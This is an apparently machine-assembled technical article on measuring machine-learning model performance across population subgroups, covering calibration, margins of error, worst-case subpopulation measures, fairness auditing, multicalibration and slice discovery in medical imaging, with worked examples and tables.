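When groups are defined without the label, accuracy by group can hide a model's failure to detect a rare condition. One of SubpopBench's X-ray collections combines images from two hospitals, and fewer than 2% of the patients have pneumonia. A model trained in the ordinary way never predicted pneumonia, yet its average accuracy was 98.3%. Given how Yang and colleagues built the collection, such a model would be about 87% accurate at one hospital and 99.8% at the other, and neither figure would show that it missed every case. The trained model's AUC was 0.931, so it ranked patients well and needed only a lower cut-off for predicting pneumonia.

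For a test like this, a developer should report sensitivity, specificity and precision for each group at the cut-off used in practice. Because precision depends on prevalence, the developer should calculate it using the prevalence expected in each group, not that in the test set.

### Calibration and the cost of errors

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 20% needs to know whether about 20% of such patients become ill. Calibration over the whole population does not guarantee this for each group. Suppose that, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the true rate is 19% in the common group and 39% in the rare one. If the rare group makes up 5% of these patients, the overall rate is 20% and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If its share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 25%. A model that is calibrated within every group stays calibrated for any mix of those groups.

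Group DRO's calibration error of 22 points on the hospital notes probably arose because training gave deaths far more weight than their real frequency warranted, which made the predicted risks too high for the real population. Adjusting the predicted odds to match the true death rate can often correct this.

According to Pfohl and colleagues, calibration is necessary but not sufficient for the best possible prediction. For example, a model that gave every patient the average risk for their group would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help decide which members of the group to treat.

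Calibration by group can still show that a model performs worse for a group than it needs to. In experiments predicting income from census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that the same predicted probability corresponded to a different actual outcome rate for people in the "Other" racial and ethnic category than for everyone else. Giving the model each person's race and ethnicity did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. They suggest that the single model may have fitted this group badly because the data included relatively few of its members.

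To choose between models, a developer also has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. One way is to calculate the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − c × false positives) / number of people,

where c is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding a true case. If c is 0.1, finding one true case is worth ten false alarms.

| Value of c | Ordinary training, net benefit per 1,000 patients | Group DRO, net benefit per 1,000 patients |
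|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.33 | 15 | About 0 |

Group DRO is the better choice on the hospital notes only if finding one patient who would die is worth at least about four false alarms. A hospital with that preference could probably do about as well by lowering the ordinary model's cut-off, since the two models have nearly the same AUC.

Reporting net benefit also keeps readers from concluding that a model has become worse just because its sensitivity or specificity fell. When Pfohl and colleagues gave simulated models information about each person's group, one of these measures often rose while the other fell, but net benefit generally improved. Net benefit is useful for comparing two models on the same group but less useful for comparing groups, because a group in which the disease is common has more true cases to find.

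### How many cases does each group need?

If a model is right on a fraction a of the n test cases from a group, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is approximately

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

| Test cases from the group | Margin when accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 680 | 3.0 points |
| 1,540 | 2.0 points |

With 50 cases, a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 69% to 91%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The gap between two groups' accuracies is less certain than either accuracy, because both contain sampling error. If each group has 50 cases and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error on the gap is nearly 16 points. Even with 680 cases in each group, it is more than four points.

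The formula is unreliable when a model makes few or no errors. If the model is right on all 50 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. A useful rule is that a model with no errors on n cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 cases.

Two other mistakes make a test look more precise than it is. The first is to count repeated cases as independent. A set of 680 photographs of 50 people gives much less information about a group than photographs of 680 people, because a model that fails on one photograph of a person will often fail on another. The second is to count cases that don't affect the metric. Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so if 5% of a group has it, a random sample needs about 13,600 members of the group to include 680 who are sick.

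### The lowest of many groups

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 20 groups, and the developer tests it on 50 cases from each group. Some groups will score above 80% by chance and others below. On average, the lowest score will be about 69%. A reader who took this for the true worst-group accuracy would infer a gap of about 11 points that doesn't exist.

The lowest score would average about 65% with 100 such groups, and about 77% with 20 groups of 680 cases each. Dividing the population more finely can therefore make the same model's worst group look weaker, even if the new groups are no harder than the old ones.

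*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) gives an approximate formula for this effect. If G groups have the same true accuracy μ and their measured accuracies have a standard deviation of σ, the lowest will average about

μ − σ√(2 ln G).

For 20 groups of 50 cases, the approximation gives about 66% instead of 69% because it exaggerates the drop when the number of groups is fairly small. Real groups also differ in difficulty, so the lowest score reflects both real weakness and bad luck, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

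The paper proposes averaging the accuracies of the M worst groups, with M set to 3 in its experiments. The researchers tested this on photographs redrawn in different artistic styles. Each group was a combination of subject and style, and most training pictures of a given subject had the same style. They used one training method, which discards examples until every group is the same size, and compared different ways of choosing its settings. They then measured worst-group accuracy on new images, averaging over 50 runs. The table gives the results with 64 groups.

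| Dataset | Settings chosen by worst group | Settings chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Plants | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Aircraft | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Dogs | 34.9% | 34.3% |

Choosing settings by average accuracy on the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst group in five of the six datasets, although the gain for aircraft could be due to chance. Even choosing by overall average accuracy did better than choosing by the worst group in four of the six. With 16 groups, the three-group average did better in only three of the six, so its advantage seems to depend on having many groups.

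These experiments concern choosing a model's settings, not reporting its performance. When reported, the average accuracy of the three worst groups varies less than the minimum but is still too low. In the example with 20 equally accurate groups, it would be about 71%.

A developer can avoid this bias by splitting the test data in half, as SHIFT does, and using one half to identify the worst group and the other to measure accuracy on it. The measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate for that group, though another group may actually be worse. Splitting also halves the number of cases used to measure accuracy, so it works poorly with 50 cases per group.

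Alternatively, the developer can report every group with a wider margin. Replacing 1.96 in the formula with about 3.0 gives about a 95% chance that all 20 intervals contain the true accuracies. For a group with 50 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the margin grows from 11 percentage points to 17.

### Borrowing strength across overlapping groups

Groups shrink quickly when a developer combines attributes. Two sexes, four age bands and five languages make 40 groups. A test set with thousands of cases may contain only 20 older women who speak a particular language, even if it contains hundreds of older people, hundreds of women and hundreds of speakers of that language. Statisticians use multilevel models to combine evidence from the small group with evidence from the larger ones.

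Suppose the model is right on 11 of those 20 women, or 55%, while the results for age, sex and language separately suggest an accuracy of 75%. A multilevel model estimates the group's accuracy as

w × 55% + (1 − w) × 75%, where w = τ² / (τ² + v).

Here v is the sampling variance of the group's own result, and τ is how far a group's true accuracy typically departs from the accuracy predicted from its separate attributes. The model estimates τ from all the groups together. If τ is 6 points, w is about 0.28 and the estimate is 69%. The group's own result counts more when the group has more cases. With 200 cases and the same measured accuracy of 55%, w would be about 0.79 and the estimate 59%.

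Such estimates are usually closer to the truth on average than the raw figures, and they make it less likely that a group ranks lowest because of bad luck. But they can hide the failure that the developer combined the attributes to find. If the model works for women and for older people but fails for older women, a small sample of older women will pull their estimate towards the high accuracy predicted from sex and age separately. The developer should therefore publish the raw accuracy and the number of cases beside the estimate, and collect more cases wherever the raw accuracy and the estimate are far apart.

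### Designing the test set

Most cases in a random test set come from groups that the developer already understands well. Over-sampling a rare group, which means testing more of its members than a random sample would include, only slightly reduces precision for the other groups. The table gives 95% margins of error for Model A under three ways of dividing 2,000 test cases among the groups.

| Test cases | Accuracy on the rare group | Average at a 5% share | Average at a 30% share |
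|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rare, 1,900 common | ±9.6 points | ±1.0 points | ±2.9 points |
| 680 rare, 1,320 common | ±3.7 points | ±1.0 points | ±1.3 points |
| 1,000 rare, 1,000 common | ±3.0 points | ±1.2 points | ±1.2 points |

Moving 580 cases from the common group to the rare one cuts the margin of error for the rare group by more than half and barely changes it for the average over today's population. It also makes the forecast of the average if the rare group were 30% of the population more than twice as precise, which matters if the population is likely to change.

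The developer then has to weight each group's accuracy by that group's real share. Model A would be right on about 84% of all cases in the test set with 680 rare cases, but weighting its group accuracies by 95% and 5% gives the correct average of 94.2%.

Similarly, a developer who includes extra sick people to measure sensitivity has to recalculate precision at the real prevalence.

Over-sampling works only if the extra cases are typical of the group. If all the extra patients come from one specialist clinic, the result measures the model's accuracy at that clinic, and weighting by group share cannot correct the mismatch.

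### What regulators require or advise

The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document each system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe the system's performance for those groups. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and medicine.

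These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the European Parliament adopted amendments in June and that the resulting regulation delayed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. Mills reports that the obligations on risk management and data governance are unchanged, so developers will still have to produce the group figures, but later. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only provide more time.

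The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses subgroup reporting mainly through guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. Its 2017 guidance on clinical studies of medical devices recommends analysing and reporting results by age, race and ethnicity. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI advises manufacturers to report performance for relevant patient groups, with confidence intervals. The draft may be revised, so manufacturers should check for a later version before applying.

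Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a general minimum number of test cases per group. A manufacturer could report 80% accuracy for a group based on 50 patients, and a reader could tell only from the margin of error that the true accuracy might be below 70%.

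## How can a model be tested against groups nobody has named?

A developer can report accuracy by group only for groups that somebody has thought to list. The people a model serves worst may share a combination of attributes that nobody considered, such as an age, a language and a type of phone. A developer can still check how badly the model serves such people by measuring the average error in the worst-served fraction of all cases, or by searching through every group that a simple rule can define.

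### The worst fraction of a given size

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia develop a measure called worst-case subpopulation performance. The developer chooses a set of attributes, Z, and a minimum group size, α. For each combination of attributes, the developer estimates the model's expected loss, which can be the error rate or another measure of how wrong a prediction is. The developer then averages this expected loss over the fraction α of cases where it is highest.

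Suppose Z divides the cases into five segments.

| Segment | Share of all cases | Error rate | Contribution to the worst 20% of cases | Contribution to the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% | None | None |
| 2 | 30% | 6% | None | None |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 5% | None |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 5% |

The average error is 8.9%, but it is 22.5% among the worst 20% of cases and 30% among the worst 10%. Calculating these figures doesn't require anyone to decide in advance that segments 4 and 5 belong together.

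To define the measure exactly, write P for the population and μ(Z) for the expected loss among cases with attributes Z. A subpopulation Q is large enough to count if P is a mixture of Q and some other population Q′:

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α.

Worst-case subpopulation performance, W_α, is the highest average of μ(Z) over all such Q.

The condition means that no kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as it is in P. W_α is therefore also the highest average loss that can result from a change of mix within this limit, provided the expected loss for each kind of case stays the same. When α is 20%, a kind of case can become at most five times as common. Segment 5 can grow from 5% of cases to 25% and segment 4 from 10% to 50%, which leaves 25% for segment 3. The average error in that population is 0.25 × 40% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 22.5%.

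Nobody needs to search through all the possible subpopulations, because W_α also equals

the minimum over η of: η + (1/α) × the average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0).

Investors use the same formula, conditional value-at-risk, to calculate a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes. The best η, the one that gives the lowest result, is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. In the example with α at 20%, that loss is segment 3's error rate of 10%, and the formula gives 10 + (0.05 × 30 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.20 = 22.5%. An η of 6% gives 24.5%, and an η of 20% gives 25%.

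### The smallest size that passes

Instead of fixing α, a developer can set the highest acceptable error and find the smallest fraction that meets it. Suppose the limit is 25%. Segments 4 and 5 together make up 15% of cases and have an average error of 26.7%, which is above the limit. Adding cases from segment 3 lowers the average to 25% when the fraction reaches about 16.7%.

Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better. Here it means that any subpopulation defined by Z that makes up at least one-sixth of the cases has an average error of 25% or less. The overall average will also stay within that limit if the mix of cases changes, as long as no kind of case becomes more than six times as common. The certificate doesn't cover smaller subpopulations, such as segment 5, which has an error rate of 40%.

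The certificate also distinguishes Model A from Model B. If the rare group makes up 5% of cases and the limit is a 15% error rate, the smallest group size at which Model A passes is about 16.4% of cases. Model B passes at every size, because its error rate is no higher than 15% even in the rare group.

### Estimating the loss for people who are all different

With five large segments, the developer can count the errors in each. With dozens of attributes, a combination may occur only once in the test data. The developer then sees one loss for that combination, not the average loss over many similar cases. Li and colleagues estimate the expected losses with a second model:

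1. Take labelled cases that the original model did not train on, and split them in half.
2. On one half, train the second model to predict the original model's loss from Z. Find the cut-off that the highest fraction α of these predicted losses exceeds.
3. On the other half, average the highest fraction α of the predicted losses.
4. Correct this average for the second model's mistakes, using the actual losses of the cases above the cut-off.
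5. Swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

If there are n cases in the half used for steps 3 and 4, the correction is

(1 / αn) × the sum of (actual loss − predicted loss) over the cases above the cut-off.

Suppose that half contains 1,000 cases and α is 10%. The second model picks out 100 cases and predicts an average error rate of 26% for them, but the original model gets 30 wrong. The correction adds four percentage points, raising the estimate to 30%. In effect, the second model only selects the worst fraction, whose error rate is measured from the original model's results on fresh cases.

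Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even when the second model's error shrinks more slowly. But if the second model ranks cases badly, some of the worst-served people will be missing from the worst fraction, and the estimate will tend to be too low. A developer could then wrongly certify the model.

### Warfarin doses

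Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues compared four models for predicting the dose, using records of 4,788 patients. They put every available feature in Z, including age, race, genetic markers and other medicines. They suggest an α of 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up about that share of the data.

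A simple linear regression did about as well as three other models, both on average and in the worst 5%. This is useful for a hospital that prefers a model its doctors can understand. However, all four models did much worse on small subpopulations, with a loss of up to six times the average at an α of 5%.

The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss corresponds to a typical error about 2.4 times as large on that scale. The result does not identify the patients concerned, which is the task of slice discovery methods. It also does not show that a better model could predict their doses. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the best achievable performance differs between subpopulations, which makes it hard to say what a "worst case" should mean.

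### Choosing a satellite-image model before the future arrives

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could use the measure to pick the model that would do best on later images in FMoW-WILDS, the land-use dataset. They calculated it from images taken up to 2013, then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the four models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The fourth was a version of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

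| Model | Earlier accuracy | Earlier average loss | Later accuracy | Later accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The models were almost equally accurate on the earlier data. The DenseNet trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to make a model rely on features that work in every setting, had the lowest average loss there but the lowest overall accuracy on the later data. CLIP had a much lower loss than the others in the worst subpopulations, and it did best on the later data, both overall and in Africa.

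This is encouraging, but the test is lenient. Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had found it robust, including on this dataset. They also compared two older networks with versions of CLIP that had about the same accuracy on the earlier data, and CLIP again had lower worst-case loss and higher accuracy on the later data. But all these comparisons involve the CLIP family. Of the two older networks, the one with the lower worst-case loss had the larger drop in accuracy on the later data (eight points, against six).

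The loss may also have favoured CLIP. It was the cross-entropy loss, which is very high when a model gives the correct label a very low probability. To handicap CLIP, Li and colleagues adjusted its confidence to raise its average loss from about 1.6 to the level of the worst competitor. The adjustment seems likely to have made CLIP less confident, because its loss barely rose on the later images. If so, it also limited CLIP's largest losses. A model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of about 4.1 on every image, so no subpopulation would have a higher loss than any other.

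The measure could not have predicted the problem in Africa, because the region did not look weak in the earlier images. An α of 17% would have allowed for the growth in Africa's share, but no certificate based on those images could have accounted for the collapse in accuracy there.

### When every model appears to fail

The measure becomes useless if Z contains too much information. Suppose Z includes the label and every feature the model uses. For a fixed model, these determine whether each prediction is right, so the expected error for each case is either 0% or 100%. The worst fraction then consists of the model's mistakes, plus some correct predictions if there are too few mistakes to fill it.

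If the overall error rate is e, the error rate on the worst fraction α becomes e/α, up to a maximum of 100%. The model with the five segments has an error rate of 8.9%, so its error rate would be 44.5% on its worst 20% and 100% on its worst 5%. Any model whose overall error rate exceeds α would appear to fail completely. With an error limit of 25%, the smallest passing size would be 8.9 / 25 = 35.6%, which depends only on the average error. Two models with the same average error would therefore get the same certificate, even if they treated real groups very differently.

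Leaving the label out of Z does not always prevent this. A clear photograph of a waterbird leaves little doubt about its label, so including the whole image in Z effectively includes the label too. The robust training method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which gives extra weight to the cases with the highest losses, uses this extreme notion of a subpopulation.

Numerical predictions have a similar problem. Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every patient, so that no group is served worse than another. The 5% of patients with the largest squared errors still have about 5.6 times the average loss, which is close to the sixfold figure for warfarin. A large ratio alone is therefore not evidence of a badly served group. The warfarin result should still reflect differences that patients' records can predict, because the analysis left the correct dose out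 of Z.

Wrong labels also make a model look worse. If 5% of labels are wrong and Z includes the label and every feature, a perfect model will appear to have an error rate of 100% in its worst 5%. The effect is smaller if Z leaves out the label and the mistakes are spread evenly. In the five-segment example with a yes-or-no task, randomly reversing 5% of the labels raises the worst-20% error from 22.5% to about 25.3%, and the smallest passing size from 16.7% to about 20.5%. Labelling mistakes concentrated in one hospital or language would still look like a failure of the model there.

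### Choosing the attributes and the size

Using too few attributes hides weak groups. Suppose the records have no attribute that separates segment 5 from segment 1. Their combined error rate is 8%, so segment 4 now appears to be the worst 10% of cases, and the error rate for the worst 10% appears to be 20% when it is really 30%. The developer does not have to name the groups, but somebody must have recorded attributes that distinguish them.

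Adding an attribute can never lower the true worst-case loss, for the same reason that splitting a group can never raise the lowest group accuracy. It also makes the expected losses harder to estimate. On the satellite images, Li and colleagues got a more pessimistic result when they added location and cloud cover to region and year in Z. Adding the image's land-use category made the result sharply worse, with or without location and cloud cover, because some categories are much harder to recognise than others.

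A developer has good reason to include the land-use label in Z if land-use categories might become more or less common. If the concern is only that the model will receive more images from certain regions, including the label would test for a different kind of change. In either case, Z should leave out details that would identify individual images.

A developer can choose α by estimating how much more common any kind of case might become. If none is likely to become more than four times as common, 25% is small enough. The developer can also base α on the size of the smallest group they want to protect, as in the warfarin study. The size of the test set limits how small α can usefully be. With 1,000 cases and an α of 5%, the worst fraction contains only 50 cases, and a measured error rate of 40% has a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points. Plotting the result for a range of α values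 avoids relying on any one of them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be too conservative. The worst 10% of cases may be people with little in common, and no real population may ever consist mainly of them. A developer can avoid this by considering only groups that a simple rule describes.

### Auditing every group that a simple rule defines

Checking attributes one at a time can miss serious differences. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, with a classifier that gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, so the classifier looks fair by sex and by race, but no Black woman gets a positive label.

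One cannot require fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to groups that a chosen type of rule can define from protected attributes such as race and sex. The rule might be a combination of attributes, such as "Black and female", or a weighted sum of attributes that exceeds a cut-off. They measure the unfairness to each group as

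group's share × |rate in the group − rate in the whole population|,

where the rate can be the fraction of people who get a positive label. In the example, the unfairness to Black women is 0.25 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.125. For false positive rates, the calculation uses only people whose true label is negative. A classifier passes if no group's unfairness exceeds a chosen limit, γ.

Multiplying by the group's share keeps a classifier from failing the audit because of chance differences in tiny groups, but it also gives those groups little protection. If γ is 0.02, a group that makes up 20% of people can differ from the overall rate by at most 10 percentage points, while a group that makes up 2% can differ by any amount. A classifier that passes today can fail after the population changes. Suppose it flags 40% of a group that makes up 5% of people, and 10% of people overall. The unfairness is 0.015,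 within the limit. If the group grows to 30% of people and the classifier still flags the same fraction of people inside and outside the group, the unfairness rises to about 0.066, above the limit.

If a group is defined by which of 20 yes-or-no attributes its members must have, there are more than a million possible groups. A moderately large dataset can still give reliable estimates for all of them, because the number of cases needed grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. The difficulty is the time it takes to search through all the groups.

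Kearns and colleagues turn this search into a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second classifier to predict the original classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. If it does sufficiently better than always guessing the same decision, its rule defines a group that the original classifier treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when there may be no perfect rule. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve that task in every case, even for simple types of rule.

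Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, so an auditor can use them to search for badly treated groups. If the search finds one, the auditor can confirm the result on fresh data, but if it finds none, it may still have missed one.

The same search can help train a fairer classifier. In each round, the auditor finds the group treated most unfairly, and the learner trains a new classifier with a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds.

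Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The auditor looked for groups of communities defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race. A rule that predicts low crime everywhere has an error rate of about 30%. The procedure produced a range of classifiers, from one with an error rate of about 21% and no unfairness the auditor could find to one with 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025. If a group's low-crime communities made up 10% of all the communities, an unfairness of 0.025 would allow a gap of 25 points in the false positive rate. These results come from the training data, so they do not show how well the fairness would carry over to new communities.

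### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a similar requirement for models that predict probabilities. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires predictions to be calibrated within every large enough group that a chosen type of rule can define. If a multicalibrated model gives some members of such a group a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the outcome.

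Multicalibration is stronger than calibration for a few broad groups. Suppose half the people in a community each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and the other half each have a 30% chance. A lender that predicts 60% for everyone is calibrated for the community. But if it lends only when the predicted chance is at least 80%, it refuses everyone, including the half who are good risks. If a simple rule based on the lender's records can identify that half, multicalibration requires a prediction of about 90% for them.

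Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain why the rule must work before the outcome is known. If some people do better than a model predicted, the model's developers may have been lazy, or those people may have been lucky. Suppose a forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecasts were too pessimistic for the two dry days, but nothing distinguished those days in advance, so no forecaster could have treated them differently. Judging the forecasts on the dry days alone uses the outcome to choose the group, which is the same mistake as including the label in Z.

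To make an existing model multicalibrated, a developer repeats three steps:

1. Search for a group and a level of prediction where the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
3. Search again, because groups overlap and correcting one can disturb another.

The process must end because every correction reduces the squared error. If a correction shifts the predictions for a fraction w of people by d, the average squared error falls by w × d². Suppose the developer ignores any set of people smaller than 1% of the population and any difference smaller than five percentage points. Each correction then lowers the squared error by at least 0.000025. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25, so a developer who starts there can make at most 10,000 corrections.

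Multicalibration therefore need not reduce accuracy, as measured by squared error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it requires a more complex model, because each correction adds a rule. Searching for groups is as hard as in Kearns and colleagues' audit. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the groups get smaller. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, which they improve on, halving the minimum group size multiplies the required data by 64.

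Multicalibration's guarantee applies only to what the data record, so it does not correct biased labels. A multicalibrated model can also still be less accurate for a group whose outcomes are harder to predict.

Companies have begun to use multicalibration on a large scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method used in production that significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live comparisons. Platt scaling makes one simple adjustment to all of a model's probabilities. In genetics, *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* reports that models for predicting which genetic variants cause disease can look calibrated overall but be systematically wrong for some kinds of variant. Correcting this also helped several models rank variants better.

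A separate correction step uses data that could have helped train the original model, so it is not always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration on some benchmarks than holding out data for a correction. A developer should therefore compare the corrected model with one trained on all the data.

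### One model for many future populations

Multicalibration can also help when the population changes. In the earlier example, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a true rate of 19% in the common group and 39% in the rare one. That prediction was right on average only for the original mix of groups. A model that predicted 19% and 39% for the two groups would give the correct average for any mix.

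*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) generalises this idea. Researchers often want to estimate the average outcome in a target population where they know people's features but not their outcomes. The standard method, propensity weighting, gives more weight to the source cases that most resemble the target, but it requires new weights for every target. Kim and colleagues instead train one model on the source data, apply it to people in any target, and average its predictions.

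Let p(X) be the model's prediction for someone with features X, let Y be the outcome, and let w(X) be the number of times as common those features are in the target as in the source. If the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both populations, then

average of (Y − p(X)) in the target = average of w(X) × (Y − p(X)) in the source.

If a developer makes the right-hand side close to zero for a large collection of possible weightings, the average prediction will be nearly correct in every target that matches one of them. This is a weaker form of multicalibration, in which the groups can be weighted and the predictions need to be right only on average. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is at most slightly worse than one from propensity weighting with the same collection. How much worse it can be depends on how closely the model meets the condition and how well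 the collection describes the actual change.

The method was tested on predicting deaths within 15 years. The source was a US health survey of 20,050 adults, and the target was a different survey of 19,738. The death rate was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, partly because the source included more older people. The table shows the size of the error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

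| Group in the target | True death rate | Source rate, unadjusted | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Random forest, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

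The correction reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups that Kim and colleagues examined, all except people aged 75 or over. The corrected model did better than propensity weighting in nine groups. For people aged 18 to 24, it still predicted a death rate of 4.0% when the true rate was 2.2%. That error is only 1.8 percentage points, but because deaths were rare in this group, the predicted rate was nearly twice the true one.

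The collection of weightings matters more when the population changes drastically. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm elections, and artificially exaggerated the differences between the source and target populations. A correction based on weighted sums of features kept the overall error low. A correction based on decision trees worked well when a decision tree had generated the population change, but had considerable error when a smoother formula had generated it.

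These results concern the average outcome in a population, but the theorem also applies if Y records whether a classifier made a mistake. A developer could train a model to predict Model A's mistakes, correct that model in the same way, and use it to estimate Model A's average error in a new population without new labels. The estimate would be wrong if the relation between the recorded features and the mistakes had changed, as it probably did when the employment model was moved from West Virginia to Maryland.

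## Can unknown groups be found, or can something stand in for them?

Developers often can't search medical images by recorded attributes, because the images may come with little more than a diagnosis. They then have to look in the images themselves for groups on which the model performs poorly, or infer who belongs to which group.

### The collapsed lungs without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification. A single label can cover several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a model may handle some of them badly.

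In the main example, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each image of a collapsed lung in the test set showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Precision |
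|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall AUC hid this because 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains. In an emergency department, where few patients would have a drain yet, the AUC could fall to about 0.77 without any change to the network. (If all three AUCs used the same X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall figure should be about 0.91, so the published numbers do not quite fit together.)

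Another way to find such groups is to list the likely ones in advance and label them. A radiologist did this for a network that detects hip fractures. The network found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. Reviewing a model's errors doesn't require such a list, but a reviewer can easily overlook a rare pattern.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also searched for groups automatically, by clustering images of collapsed lungs according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known types of case.

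### How Domino finds slices

Researchers call a coherent group with a high error rate a slice, and the search for such groups slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed one of the most widely used methods. It has three steps:

1. Convert each image into a list of numbers with a network such as CLIP, which gives similar numbers to a picture and to a sentence describing it.
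2. Sort the images into slices whose members have similar numbers, similar true labels and similar predictions.
3. Average the numbers for each slice, subtract the average for the slice's most common label, and find the closest match among thousands of candidate phrases.

In the second step, the probability that a case belongs to a slice is proportional to

slice's share of cases × P(numbers | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ.

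Domino starts with a rough set of slices, calculates the probability that each example belongs to each slice, updates each slice to fit its probable members, and repeats until the slices barely change.

The developer chooses γ, which controls how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. Suppose the model predicts "healthy" for an X-ray of a collapsed lung, and the image looks equally typical of two slices of the same size. In both slices, 80% of the cases are collapsed lungs, but the model predicts "healthy" for 80% of the first slice and 10% of the second. If γ is 0, the image has a 50% chance of belonging to each slice. If γ is 1, its chance of belonging to the first is about 89%. A very large γ groups errors of the same type together even when the images have little else in common.

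### Tests with known answers

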